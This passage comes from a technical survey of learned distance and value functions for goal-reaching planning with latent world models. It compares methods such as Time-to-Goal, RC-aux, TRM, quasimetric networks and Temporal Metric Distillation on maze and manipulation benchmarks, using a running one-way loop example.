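Two states a few steps apart resemble each other, so $q$ is large and the distance is small. As the number of steps between them grows, they resemble each other less, and $q$ falls and then levels off. After that, the distance can grow only if $B$ does, and $B$ hardly changed in Yu and Ye's measurements. This fits LeWorldModel's training, where part of the loss pushes all latent states towards one bell-shaped distribution, regardless of when they occur in an episode.

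For example, if $B$ is always 2 and $q(k)$ is $0.8^k$, the average squared distance is 0.40 for states one step apart and 0.72 for states two steps apart. It rises only from 1.79 to 1.83 between 10 and 11 steps, and from 1.977 to 1.982 between 20 and 21 steps, so the planner gets the least guidance when the goal is furthest away.

Yu and Ye tested this on 50 recorded runs in each of two mazes, AntMaze (with a four-legged robot) and FourRoom (with four connected rooms). They took two states from the same run, five environment steps apart, and checked whether the one nearer in time to a later goal had the smaller latent distance to it. When the goal was roughly 90 to 115 steps away, this was true in 53.4% of comparisons in AntMaze and 50.3% in FourRoom, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

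### Training on the order of states

Yu and Ye's remedy, also called Time-to-Goal, adds a small network $f_\theta$ to the frozen world model. The network maps latent states into a new space, where straight-line distance replaces the old cost:

$$d_\theta(z_a, z_b) = \alpha_\theta \,\lVert f_\theta(z_a) - f_\theta(z_b) \rVert_2$$

The scale $\alpha_\theta$ is a positive number that the training also adjusts. Each training example is a triple of states from one recording: an anchor, a near state that comes some steps later, and a far state that comes later still. The loss asks for the far state to be at least a margin $m$ further from the anchor than the near state:

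$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; m + d_\theta(z_{\text{anchor}}, z_{\text{near}}) - d_\theta(z_{\text{anchor}}, z_{\text{far}})\big)$$

Yu and Ye set the margin to 1. If the near state is at distance 4.0 and the far state at 4.3, the loss is 0.7, and training widens the gap. If the far state is at 5.5, the loss is 0, so the pair has no effect on training. TRM learns how many steps separate two states, while Time-to-Goal learns only which of two states comes later, so its output ranks states but has no fixed unit.

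The triples come from windows of up to 23 model steps for the mazes and 15 for the manipulation tasks. Each model step covers five environment steps. For long separations, the share of correct comparisons rose to 67.7% in AntMaze and 61.5% in FourRoom. The comparisons are still wrong about a third of the time, but a moderate improvement in ranking can have a large effect on success because a planner compares many candidates and plans again as it approaches the goal.

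The planner also makes a slightly different comparison from the one used in training. Training compares the distances from an earlier anchor state to two later states, while the planner compares the distances from several candidate states to a later goal. Time-to-Goal gives the same distance in both directions, so it treats the two comparisons as equivalent, which is reasonable only where the agent can go back the way it came.

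Yu and Ye tested the method on 50 tasks in each of four environments, with three random seeds. One version scored only the end of each rollout, which meant the last two predicted states, or just the last one in Cube. The other averaged the distance over every predicted state:

| Task | Latent distance | Time-to-Goal, end of rollout | Time-to-Goal, every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 18.0% | 58.7% | 48.3% |
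| FourRoom | 40.7% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| PushT | 40.0% | 51.3% | 42.0% |
| Cube (moving a cube with a robot arm) | 32.0% | 63.3% | 4.0% |
| Average | 32.7% | 63.0% | 43.9% |

Time-to-Goal's average of 63.0% is slightly above the 61.7% of the best hierarchical model, which uses three levels of world model to divide a long task into subgoals. Time-to-Goal adds 0.18 million parameters to the basic model, and the hierarchical model adds 21.6 million. The hierarchical model was clearly better in both mazes, with 73.3% in AntMaze and 96.0% in FourRoom. The gain on Cube is harder to interpret than the others because Time-to-Goal planned two model steps ahead there, while the version with latent distance planned four.

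### Scoring every step

Scoring every step reduced success on Cube from 63.3% to 4.0%. Yu and Ye explain that the arm must reach and grasp the cube before the cube can move towards its goal position, and the states during the approach may still have a large learned distance to the goal. Scoring those states favours actions that reduce the distance early, even if those actions spoil the grasp. Scoring only the last state lets the planner choose any preparation that leads to a good end.

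The loop shows the same effect with latent distance. Over three actions, the road passes through B, C and G, and its squared distances add up to 13 + 4 + 0 = 17. The skid passes through S and stays at X, for a total of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. A planner that minimizes this sum chooses the skid, even though the road reaches the goal. PLDM's original planner, as Sobal and colleagues describe it, also adds up latent distances over the whole rollout, so it can make the same mistake.

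If the step distance were exact, adding it up over every state in a plan would still favor the shortest route. One action can reduce the distance by at most one, and the shortest route reduces it by one every time, so no other route is closer to the goal after the same number of actions. The failure on Cube therefore suggests that the learned distance, or the predicted state it scores, was wrong partway through the task. The drop is surprisingly large given that plans were only two model steps long, so scoring every step added just one intermediate state to the total. Yu and Ye did not test their explanation separately.

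### Changing the world model instead of the cost

TRM and Time-to-Goal leave the latent states unchanged. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li et al., 2026) instead retrains the world model so that its latent distance becomes more useful. Its method, RC-aux, changes LeWorldModel's training in two ways.

The first concerns prediction. LeWorldModel learns to predict only one step ahead. RC-aux trains it on whole rollouts and penalises the error at each of the next $K$ steps, so the model also must stay accurate when its inputs are its own earlier predictions.

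RC-aux also adds a reachability head, a small network $R_\phi(z, z', h)$ that estimates the probability that the agent can get from $z$ to $z'$ within a budget of $h$ steps. If $z'$ appears 12 steps after $z$ in a recording, the training label is 1 for a budget of 15 steps and 0 for a budget of 8. States from different recordings get the label 0 for every budget. Without examples where the budget is too small, the head could ignore $h$ and learn only whether two states come from the same recording. Training the head also updates the encoder, which changes the latent states themselves.

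The planner can keep using ordinary latent distance, or it can reduce the cost of rollouts that the head considers feasible:

$$C_{\text{RC}} = C \cdot \max\big(m,\; 1 - \lambda R\big)$$

The head estimates the probability of reaching the goal from each intermediate state in the remaining steps, and $R$ is the highest of these estimates. The small floor $m$ keeps the factor above zero. On Wall, a navigation task with an obstacle, $\lambda$ was 0.85. Only 15% of the latent distance then counts for a rollout with $R = 1$, so it can rank above a rollout with $R = 0$ even if its latent distance is more than six times as large.

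*Predictive but Not Plannable* separates the contributions of these changes on two tasks:

| Version | TwoRoom | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel with extra training | 84.8% | 52.8% |
| Multi-step prediction only | 86.4% | 69.6% |
| Reachability labels only | 92.4% | 60.0% |
| Both | 93.2% | 74.8% |
| Both, with the head also used in planning | 98.0% | 83.6% |

On TwoRoom, most of the gain comes from the reachability labels. On Wall, better prediction contributes more, so only part of the improvement comes from correcting the distance. In the main comparison, RC-aux also raised success on Reacher from 82.8% to 87.2% and on Cube from 72.8% to 76.0%. Success on PushT barely changed (91.2% before, 90.8% after).

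*Predictive but Not Plannable* also tried training a head to predict the number of steps instead of the yes-or-no labels. Combined with multi-step prediction, this reached 87.6% on TwoRoom and 63.6% on Wall, where multi-step prediction alone did better. This doesn't contradict TRM's success, because the step-count head only shaped the latent states and the planner still used latent distance, whereas in TRM the step count is what the planner minimizes.

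LeWorldModel succeeds in nearly 90% of TwoRoom episodes in the main comparison for RC-aux, but in 7.0% in the main comparison for TRM. The results differ because the RC-aux tests use goals that a recording reached 25 steps after the start, while the TRM tests use goals selected for distance. Latent distance can also work well with other latent states. *DINO-WM*, which plans with features from a large pretrained image model, has reported success rates of 100% on TwoRoom and 96% on Wall, though these figures don't come from matched runs.

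The three methods differ mainly in what they leave unchanged and what they learn from:

| | TRM | Time-to-Goal | RC-aux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Encoder and dynamics model | Encoder and dynamics model | Neither |
| Supervision | Number of steps between two recorded states | Which of two later states comes first | Whether a later state appears within $h$ steps |
| Output | Estimated number of steps | Distance without a fixed unit | Probability of arriving within $h$ steps |
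| Use in planning | Replaces latent distance | Replaces latent distance | Optional discount on latent distance |

None of these methods needs rewards or human-labeled states. Adding a new cost function to a frozen world model is easy, but no cost function can recover details the encoder dropped or correct wrong predictions. RC-aux can improve both the encoder and the predictions, but it requires retraining the world model. The tests used different goals, so the success rates don't show which method is best.

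### What the recordings must cover

All three methods can learn only from the trips that the recordings contain, and TRM's success depends heavily on how long those trips are. Li, Wang and colleagues trained it on 100,000 pairs of states drawn from whole episodes, and on the same number of pairs limited to states at most 50 steps apart. Success on the 40 distance-matched goals averaged 97.5% with the first set and 36.7% with the second. A network trained only on short separations has to extrapolate when the goal is further away, which is when the planner needs a reliable ranking.

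The amount of data matters too. One model reached 17.5% with pairs drawn at random from 5,000 recorded frames, and 90.0% with five times as many pairs drawn from 100,000 frames.

Leaving places out of the training data can harm the network more than leaving out some path lengths. Li, Wang and colleagues trained a version of the network on 25,000 states that were all at least 95 pixels from the doorway. The labels were true path lengths instead of step counts, and half of the pairs had one state in each room. The network still succeeded in 0% of episodes and ranked the best candidate at 34.6% on average, no better than latent distance. When half of the states came from within 70 pixels of the doorway, success rose to 100% and the best candidate's average rank improved to 0.5%. Random sampling over the whole map also gave 100% success, so ordinary data was sufficient here. The experiment used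 a single trained world model.

In their two-room environment, Sobal and colleagues kept the training data at 3 million recorded steps but excluded every trajectory that passed through the door. PLDM's success fell from 79.6% to 34.4%. HILP, which learns a latent space whose distances match step counts and then trains a policy to move through it, stayed at 100%. A model can therefore learn step distances by combining shorter trips, even if no single recording covers the whole route. As described, TRM and Time-to-Goal take all the states in a training example from one recording, so with such data their examples would never include a trip between the rooms. RC-aux could do even worse, since it labels states from different recordings as unreachable.

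A learned distance also depends on the layout in which the agent collected its data. Li, Wang and colleagues moved the doorway along the wall without retraining anything. Planning with the network trained on true path lengths then succeeded in 70% of episodes for one new position and 44% for another, compared with 7% and 4% for latent distance. When they rotated the wall by a quarter turn, success fell to 0% and the best candidate ranked at 70.3%, worse than chance. The frozen dynamics model had not been trained on such a wall either, so the learned distance may not be the only cause. In tests by Sobal and colleagues on unfamiliar mazes, PLDM with its plain latent distance generalised best, while HILP, which had done well in the familiar rooms, did poorly.

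### When better ranking does not bring success

Even with a good ranking, much of the PushT task remains unsolved. The agent has to push a T-shaped block into a given position and angle, and small differences in contact change where the block ends up. Li, Wang and colleagues trained their network on the true distance between task states, which combines the positions of the block and pusher with the block's angle. They then put the network's output and the latent distance on the same scale and added them.

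For goals 50 steps away, the network alone raised the rank correlation with the true final distance from 0.49 to 0.96. The combined cost, with a correlation of 0.82, raised success only from 40.0% to 52.7%. For goals 75 steps away, the combined cost reduced the average final distance from about 220 to 104, but success rose only from 16.0% to 22.0%. Success requires a close match in both position and angle, so a plan can end much nearer to the goal and still fail. For the most distant goals, few of the sampled candidates came close enough to count as successes, so the ranking had few successful plans to choose from. Errors in predicting contact also reduce success.

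For goals only 25 steps away, latent distance succeeded in 88% of episodes, and replacing it with the network's learned cost reduced this to 78%. Latent distance seems to keep fine physical detail that the learned cost loses, which is a reason to combine the two for manipulation.

A step count taken from recordings also ignores direction. Suppose one recording of the car on the loop runs from G to A and then into the skid at S. TRM gives the pair G and S the label 2, the same label it gives B and G, although the car can get from B to G but can never return from S.

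## Distances that differ by direction: quasimetrics and goal-reaching values

Latent distance, Time-to-Goal and TRM all give the same distance from the goal G to the skid at S as from S to G, although the car can get from G to S but not back. A distance that avoids this error has to depend on direction.

### Why the step distance is a quasimetric

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, write the step distance for a world without chance as:

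$$d^*(s,g) = \min\{T \ge 0 : \text{some sequence of } T \text{ actions takes the agent from } s \text{ to } g\}$$

They then prove that $d^*$ is a quasimetric, which means that it is never negative, is zero from any state to itself, and obeys the triangle inequality $d(s,g) \le d(s,w) + d(w,g)$. The proof takes three steps:

1. A number of actions cannot be negative.
2. The empty sequence leaves the agent where it is, so $d^*(s,s) = 0$. Zero actions lead to no other state.
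3. Take a shortest sequence from $s$ to $w$ and append a shortest sequence from $w$ to $g$. The result leads from $s$ to $g$, so the shortest route from $s$ to $g$ cannot be longer. If either part is infinite, the inequality holds anyway.

An ordinary metric must also be the same in both directions. The proof does not need this, and on the loop it is false:

| From \ to | A | B | C | G | S | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
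| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| G | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| S | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 0 | 1 |
| X | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 0 |

The trip from A to G takes three moves, and the trip back takes one. A symmetric distance could use 2 for both and be wrong by one move each way. No single value works for S and G, because one direction takes two moves and the other is impossible.

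Better prediction doesn't solve this problem, and it doesn't even guarantee a sensible symmetric distance. Sommer and Schilling show that anyone can stretch or rotate the latent space of a perfect world model and adjust the dynamics model to match. If $A$ is an invertible matrix, the new model uses

$$E_A(s) = A\,E(s), \qquad h_A(z,a) = A\,h(A^{-1}z,\,a)$$

where $E$ is the encoder and $h$ the dynamics model. Its predictions are still perfect, but the distances have changed. On the loop, S is at distance 1 from G and C is at distance 2. Tripling the first coordinate moves S to a distance of 3 and leaves C at 2, so the ranking flips. Sommer and Schilling prove that such a change can reverse the order of two goals and make the gap between them as large as one likes, provided the goals lie in different directions from the agent. LeWorldModel's second loss term does discourage such stretching,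 since it favours an equal spread in all directions, but an equal spread has no particular connection with step counts.

### The link between distance and value

A step distance is also a value function in disguise. Suppose the agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it arrives at $g$, and nothing after that. Without discounting, the best possible total is

$$V^*(s) = -d^*(s,g)$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, later steps cost less, and the total becomes

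$$V^*(s) = -\left(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{d^*-1}\right) = -\frac{1-\gamma^{d^*(s,g)}}{1-\gamma}$$

A designer can instead give a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 before it. The value is then

$$V^*(s) = \gamma^{d^*(s,g)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d^*(s,g) = \frac{\ln V^*(s)}{\ln \gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, state A has a value of −3 under the undiscounted step cost, −2.71 under the discounted step cost and 0.729 under the arrival reward. For state S, the values are −∞, −10 and 0, respectively. In a deterministic world, all three rank states in the same order, so an agent that maximises any of them takes the shortest route.

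Discounting makes distant states hard to tell apart. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the 101st step adds 0.37 to the discounted distance and the 201st adds 0.13. A network's errors can easily be larger than that. *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason its learned values are unreliable far from the goal. Sommer and Schilling adjust the discount to the task, using 0.98 for goals 25 steps away and 0.99 for goals 100 steps away. The discounted distance to an unreachable goal is then 50 in the first case and 100 in the second, instead of infinity.

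### When the agent may never arrive

These definitions differ when outcomes are random. Suppose a risky route brings the agent to the goal in two steps with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it stuck forever.

Suppose an agent has a 0.9 probability of reaching a goal in exactly two steps, and otherwise never reaches it. The minimum action distance, used in *Learning the Minimum Action Distance* (Steccanella, Evans and colleagues, 2025), is the smallest number of steps after which the agent has any chance of being at the goal, which here is 2. The expected number of steps is infinite, because one attempt in ten never ends. With a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the value is $0.9 \times 0.9^2 = 0.729$. A goal that the agent is certain to reach in three steps has the same value, so the distance computed from the value is 3.

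Each definition leads to a different choice if there is also a safe route of four steps:

| Definition | Distance by the risky route | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum action distance | 2 | Risky |
| Expected number of steps | infinite | Safe |
| Discounted value, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 3 | Risky |
| Discounted value, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 12.5 | Safe |

An agent that minimises the minimum action distance would take the risky route even if it worked only once in a million attempts. An agent that minimises the expected number of steps would prefer a safe route of any length to the risky one, however small its chance of failure. If every available route carries some risk, the expected number of steps is infinite for all of them, and this agent cannot rank them.

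The discounted value combines the risk of getting stuck and the length of a detour into one measure. A probability $p$ of arriving adds $\ln p / \ln \gamma$ steps to the distance, so a 10% risk of getting stuck adds one step at $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 10.5 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$. The discount factor therefore determines how much risk the agent accepts. A discounted reward of −1 per step gives the same ranking, since at $\gamma = 0.9$ the risky route and a risk-free three-step route both have a value of −2.71.

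Steccanella and colleagues consider it an advantage that the minimum action distance doesn't change when the transition probabilities do. This is useful for learning an environment's layout, which doesn't depend on those probabilities, but an agent that uses the distance to choose a route ignores them. Under all of these distances, a wreck is no worse than a harmless dead end, because the agent never reaches the goal in either case.

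### Building the triangle inequality into the network

A network with no special structure can output distances that violate the triangle inequality. A metric residual network cannot. Sommer and Schilling use this version, which computes the distance from a latent state $z$ to a goal $z_g$:

$$d(z, z_g) = \lVert u(z) - u(z_g)\rVert_2 + \max_j\, \max\big(0,\; v_j(z_g) - v_j(z)\big)$$

A network maps each latent state to two vectors, $u$ and $v$, and the distance from a start state to a goal is the sum of two terms. The first is an ordinary distance between the $u$ vectors, which is the same in both directions. The second is the largest increase in any coordinate of $v$ from start to goal, or zero if none increases, so swapping the two states can change it. Both terms obey the triangle inequality, the second because the increase in any coordinate from start to goal is at most the increase up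 to a waypoint plus the increase after it.

The second term alone can reproduce the distances on the loop exactly. Each state gets one coordinate per destination, equal to minus the step distance to that destination. With the destinations in the order A, B, C, G, state A has coordinates (0, −1, −2, −3) and state G has (−1, −2, −3, 0). From A to G the coordinates change by −1, −1, −1 and 3, and the largest change is 3. From G to A they change by 1, 1, 1 and −3, and the largest is 1. The same construction works for any finite set of states if a large number replaces any infinite distance.

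Real tasks have too many states to give each one its own coordinate, so the network has to learn a vector with fewer coordinates. In *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025) split the coordinates into groups, apply a similar formula to each group and average the results. They credit Liu and colleagues, who introduced metric residual networks in 2023, with a proof that a large enough network of this kind can represent any quasimetric.

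Another form, the Wide Norm, as Steccanella and colleagues describe it, separates the increases from the decreases between two vectors, multiplies both by a learned matrix and takes the length of the result. An interval quasimetric embedding turns each pair of states into a set of intervals and measures how much of the number line they cover together. Steccanella and colleagues propose a simpler form, a weighted average of the largest and the mean positive difference between two vectors, and report that it does better than the more elaborate ones.

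### Learning the distance from upper bounds

The architecture rules out inconsistent distances but doesn't determine the right ones. A network that outputs 0 for every pair also obeys the triangle inequality. Quasimetric reinforcement learning, which Wang, Torralba and colleagues introduced in 2023, solves this by pushing states apart while holding observed transitions at their cost. In the notation of Steccanella and colleagues, the ideal version of the problem is

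$$\max_d \sum_{s,s'} d(s,s') \quad\text{subject to}\quad d(s,s') \le 1 \ \text{ for every possible one-step transition}$$

where $d$ must be a quasimetric. On the loop, the moves from A to B, B to C and C to G each have a distance of at most 1. By the triangle inequality, the distance from A to G is at most 3, and the maximisation pushes it up to exactly 3. Steccanella and colleagues prove that the solution is the minimum action distance for every pair of states. From S to G there is no chain of transitions to limit the distance, so it would grow without end, and a practical method has to cap it.

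For a small number of states, a standard shortest-path algorithm solves this problem exactly. With camera images, nobody can list all the possible states or transitions. Steccanella and colleagues therefore take their limits on distance from recordings. If a state appears $k$ steps after another in a recording, the distance between them is at most $k$, because the agent took a route of that length.

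TRM treats the same number as the target instead of a limit, which matters when the agent wanders. A recording of two laps of the loop contains trips from A to G of 3 steps and of 7 steps. If both are equally common, an ordinary squared error settles on their average, 5. An earlier method by Steccanella and Jonsson adds an extra penalty whenever the predicted distance exceeds the recorded one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[(d - k)^2 + w\,\max(0,\, d-k)^2\right]$$

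With $w = 8$, the best prediction falls to 3.4. An expectile loss has much the same effect. It multiplies the squared error by one weight if the prediction is too high and by another if it is too low. With weights of 0.97 and 0.03, the prediction for the two trips is 3.12.

Both corrections assume that the shortest recorded trip shows what the agent can do on purpose. If the trip was short by luck, the estimated distance will be too small. Destrade and colleagues acknowledge that their expectile loss has this bias in random environments.

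### Successor distances

A successor distance starts from how often the agent gets to the goal, and so takes the odds into account. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, relate it to value in this way:

$$d(s,g) = \ln V_g(g) - \ln V_g(s)$$

Here $V_g(s)$ is the discounted number of times the agent will be at $g$, starting from $s$. On the loop, a driver who never skids returns to G every four moves. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value is 2.91 at G and 2.12 at A. Subtracting the logarithm of the value at A from that at G cancels the effect of return visits and leaves $-\ln 0.729$, or 0.316. Dividing by $-\ln\gamma$ converts this to 3 steps.

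The network learns this distance without rewards, through contrastive learning. Each training example pairs a recorded state and action with a later state from the same recording, with nearby times more likely than distant ones. For each later state in a batch, the network must identify the state-action pair that led to it, using the negative distance as each pair's score.

The resulting distance depends on the choices of the driver in the recordings, who may not be a good driver. If that driver turns into the skid at A half the time, the value of A relative to G falls by half and the distance from A to G rises from 3 steps to 9.6, even though a better driver could still get there in 3.

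Temporal Metric Distillation, the method of Myers and colleagues, corrects this with two further constraints. It gives separate distances to states and to state-action pairs, and it requires

$$d\big(s,(s,a)\big) = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad e^{-d((s,a),g)} = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-d(s',g)}\right]$$

The first constraint sets the distance from a state to that same state with an action chosen to zero. By the triangle inequality, the distance from A to G is therefore at most the distance to G after the car has chosen B at A, which is 3. The same holds for every action, so the distance from a state is at most the distance after its best action. The second constraint averages over the next states $s'$ that an action can lead to. This keeps the distance for the two-step gamble at 3 instead of treating a lucky outcome as certain. Myers and colleagues prove that the procedure converges to the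 optimal distance if the recordings cover all states and actions.

Temporal Metric Distillation was tested on OGBench, a set of goal-reaching tasks for methods that learn only from recordings. Some of its mazes contain teleporters, which make the outcome of a move random. In one of these mazes, with a four-legged robot, Temporal Metric Distillation succeeded in 49.6% of episodes and quasimetric reinforcement learning in 2.3%. In another, with a simple moving point, the figures were 29.3% and 8.6%. But an ordinary goal-conditioned value function, with no quasimetric structure, reached 44.4% in the second maze. Averaging over random outcomes seems to help a quasimetric method a lot, but quasimetric structure is not necessarily an advantage in such mazes.

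### Directed distances inside a world model

Destrade and colleagues build the distance into the encoder. They train it so that the negative distance between two latent states approximates the value of one with the other as its goal, using the discounted cost of −1 per step and an expectile loss. Afterwards they train the dynamics model on top of the finished encoder. They compared straight-line distance with a quasimetric in a room divided by a wall, with small or large movements per action, and in unfamiliar mazes:

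| Training of the encoder | Wall, small moves | Wall, large moves | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 55% | 89% | 54% |
| Value, straight-line distance | 63% | 94% | 49% |
| Value, quasimetric | 71% | 96% | 63% |
| Value, quasimetric, trained together with prediction | 61% | 85% | 43% |

The quasimetric did best in every environment. In the wall environment, however, the agent can go back the way it came, so the true distance is the same in both directions and the gain is no evidence that direction matters. Destrade and colleagues suggest that the quasimetric helps because it makes the network more expressive. In the maze, its lead over ordinary prediction is about seven of 80 episodes, which could be chance. Combining the value and prediction losses made performance worse, so training on both does not guarantee an encoder that serves both purposes.

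Bai and Xiong (2026), in *Temporal-Distance-JEPA*, do combine them, with better results. They train LeWorldModel together with a metric residual network that predicts the number of steps from an earlier recorded state to a later one. A second term pushes states from different recordings apart, and a third trains the dynamics model on five-step rollouts. The planner can then use either the directed distance or the ordinary latent distance of the retrained encoder:

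| Task | LeWorldModel | RC-aux | Retrained, latent distance | Retrained, directed distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 97.4% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Reacher | 96.0% | 96.8% | 95.0% | 97.0% |
| PushT | 83.6% | 81.4% | 86.0% | 69.0% |
| Moving a cube | 68.0% | 81.6% | 82.2% | below 82.2% |

These are averages over ten runs of the planner with the same trained model, so they don't measure how much the results vary between training runs. Most of the differences are small, and the clear gain is on the cube task, where the planner doesn't use the directed distance. On Reacher, the directed distance does well only if the cost includes the average over the whole rollout. When Bai and Xiong scored only the last state, in a single run, its result fell to 74%, compared with 86% for LeWorldModel.

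On PushT, the directed distance ranks pairs of states by elapsed time better than latent distance does, with a rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.79, but planning with it works much worse. Almost all of the failures come after the robot has touched the block. In 50 episodes, planning failed after contact about 14 times with the directed distance and 6 times with latent distance. Switching from the directed distance to latent distance near the block raised success to 77.6%, still below the 86.0% achieved with latent distance throughout. The learned cost of Li, Wang and colleagues had the same weakness on nearby PushT goals.

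Bai and Xiong also replaced the directed head with a symmetric one. On PushT, success when planning with latent distance fell from 85.3% to 57.3%, although the planner did not use the head. The symmetric head was worse than no head, since LeWorldModel, which has none, reaches 83.6%. Leaving out the rollout loss lowered success almost as much, to 60.0%, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop is due to symmetry itself.

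Sommer and Schilling keep the world model frozen and train a critic on top of it. The critic is a metric residual network that estimates the discounted number of steps to the goal. For a goal outside the current step, the critic's training target is one step plus the discounted estimate from the next recorded state, so estimates can pass from one recording to another. An expectile loss favours shorter routes.

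They also replace the search procedure. Their planner, RP1, starts with a plan of zeros and rolls it out. A small network receives the plan, the critic's estimate for its final state and the gradient of that estimate, and outputs a change to the plan. After eight changes the agent executes the result. RP1 therefore needs nine rollouts where their cross-entropy method needs 9,000, and it plans 13 times faster on a graphics card with a single task. The following success rates separate the contribution of the critic from that of RP1:

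| Task | World model | Latent distance, cross-entropy method | Critic, cross-entropy method | Critic, RP1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 25 steps | LeWorldModel | 84.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| TwoRoom, 100 steps | LeWorldModel | 13.3% | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| TwoRoom, 100 steps | PLDM | 52.0% | 49.3% | 94.0% |
| Reacher, tight tolerance | LeWorldModel | 80.3% | 63.3% | 95.3% |
| Reacher, tight tolerance | PLDM | 80.0% | 56.3% | 87.3% |
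| Cube, 25 steps | LeWorldModel | 74.0% | 80.0% | 92.7% |
| Cube, 100 steps | LeWorldModel | 58.0% | 77.7% | 85.3% |

The cube scores overstate performance, because an arm that does nothing succeeds in 56.0% of the episodes with near goals and 45.3% of those with distant ones.

With the cross-entropy method, the critic greatly increases success on TwoRoom with LeWorldModel and on the cube task, but lowers it on Reacher. Two other standard planners did about as well or slightly better on Reacher with the critic than with latent distance. The cross-entropy method may be better at finding plans that the critic wrongly rates as good. RP1 does well with a critic of the same kind, so a low score in the fourth column doesn't show that the critic lacks the necessary information.

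The comparison also favours RP1 because Sommer and Schilling picked the pairs of critic and planner that worked best with RP1, then used the selected critic with the cross-entropy method. They trained RP1 without interaction, but chose among saved versions of the critic and planner by running 43,200 simulated episodes for each combination of task, distance and world model.

### Joining separate recordings

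Suppose one recording of the loop covers only the trip from A to C and another only the trip from C to G. Neither recording provides a label for the trip from A to G, but in a quasimetric its distance cannot exceed 2 + 1 = 3. Myers and colleagues describe this as a way to join routes through the architecture itself. The accuracy of this limit depends on the accuracy of the two shorter distances, and because it is only an upper limit, the network can still put A far too close to G.

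Discounting loosens the limit that the triangle inequality places on a combined trip. With the discounted step cost and $\gamma = 0.98$, two trips of 25 steps cost 19.83 each, so the limit for the combined trip is 39.7, while its true cost is 31.8. A critic like Sommer and Schilling's still has to learn this difference from its step-by-step targets.

OGBench makes it possible to test the claim, because it offers the same mazes with long recordings and with short pieces that the learner has to join. In the mazes for the four-legged robot, the pieces are only 4 metres long. Myers and colleagues compared several methods, each of which trained a policy instead of planning with a world model:

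| Maze and recordings | Contrastive, no triangle inequality | Contrastive, quasimetric | Temporal Metric Distillation | Quasimetric RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large, long | 82.7% | 84.1% | 81.5% | 74.6% |
| Four-legged robot, large, short | 10.8% | 29.0% | 37.3% | 18.4% |
| Humanoid, medium, long | 59.9% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| Humanoid, medium, short | 36.2% | 64.8% | 68.5% | 18.0% |
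| Four-legged robot, giant, short | 0.0% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Humanoid, giant, short | 1.5% | 0.2% | 6.3% | 0.4% |

The first two columns are the closest to a direct test of whether the triangle inequality helps, although the two methods also differ in their training loss. They perform about equally with long recordings. With short recordings, which must be joined to reach the goal, the quasimetric version does much better in the medium and large mazes, so the triangle inequality seems to help. This advantage nearly disappears in the giant mazes, and quasimetric reinforcement learning does poorly with the humanoid even when the recordings are long.

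Zheng and colleagues get further in the giant mazes by changing how the distance learns from the recordings. In their method, Multistep Quasimetric Estimation, a state's distance to the goal is compared with the distance from a waypoint, which is usually several steps later in the recording:

$$e^{-d((s,a),g)} \leftarrow \gamma^{k}\, e^{-d(s_{t+k},\,g)}$$

The number of steps $k$ is random and equals 1 in a fifth of cases. Choosing $k$ this way raised success to 26.5% on the giant humanoid maze with short recordings. With $k$ fixed at 1, the same quasimetric network succeeded in 0% of episodes, and with $k$ fixed at 50, it succeeded in 1.7%. Dropping or replacing the constraint that choosing an action adds no distance reduced success to between 7.9% and 11.3%. Every version of the network had the triangle inequality built in, so the inequality isn't sufficient by itself over such distances.

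It isn't strictly necessary either. Methods that update their estimates step by step can also join recordings, since information from one recording can reach another through a state they share. HILP did this in Sobal and colleagues' two-room tests.

Zheng and colleagues also tested their method on a real robot arm, using training data in which objects were moved one at a time. Given a picture of the final scene, the arm had to move up to four objects one after another. It succeeded in 12 of 15 trials with one object, 10 with two, 4 with three and 2 with four. If the arm had kept its 80% success rate for each object, about 6 of the 15 four-object trials should have succeeded. The best competing method succeeded in 6 trials with two objects, 1 with three and none with four. The arm can therefore combine tasks that appeared only separately in its training data, but its reliability falls quickly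 as the number of objects grows.

Joining recordings can also produce a route that doesn't exist. Suppose one recording ends at a sharp bend with the car going fast, and another starts at the same bend with the car going slowly. A single frame looks the same in both cases. If the encoder gives them the same latent state, the triangle inequality connects the two recordings, and the learned distance is based on a drive that would take the car off the road. Sommer and Schilling had a similar problem on Reacher, where one frame doesn't show how fast the joints are turning, so they gave the critic two frames.

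## Recognising failures, and states from which failure can no longer be avoided

A distance to the goal does not distinguish a wreck from a harmless dead end, so the agent needs a second number that measures danger. For the car on the one-way loop, the simplest choice is a penalty at X, off the road. But a planner that looks one action ahead from A would miss this penalty, because A leads only to B or to the skid S, where the car is still on the road. Once the car is at S, the planner can detect the penalty, but by then every action leads to X.

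Control theory therefore distinguishes two sets of states. The failure set contains the states that are failures, which on the loop is only X. The unsafe set contains every state from which the agent can no longer avoid failure, so it contains both S and X. A person decides which states belong in the failure set, and can often do so by looking at a photograph. The unsafe set follows from the failure set and the dynamics, and computing it is called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis.

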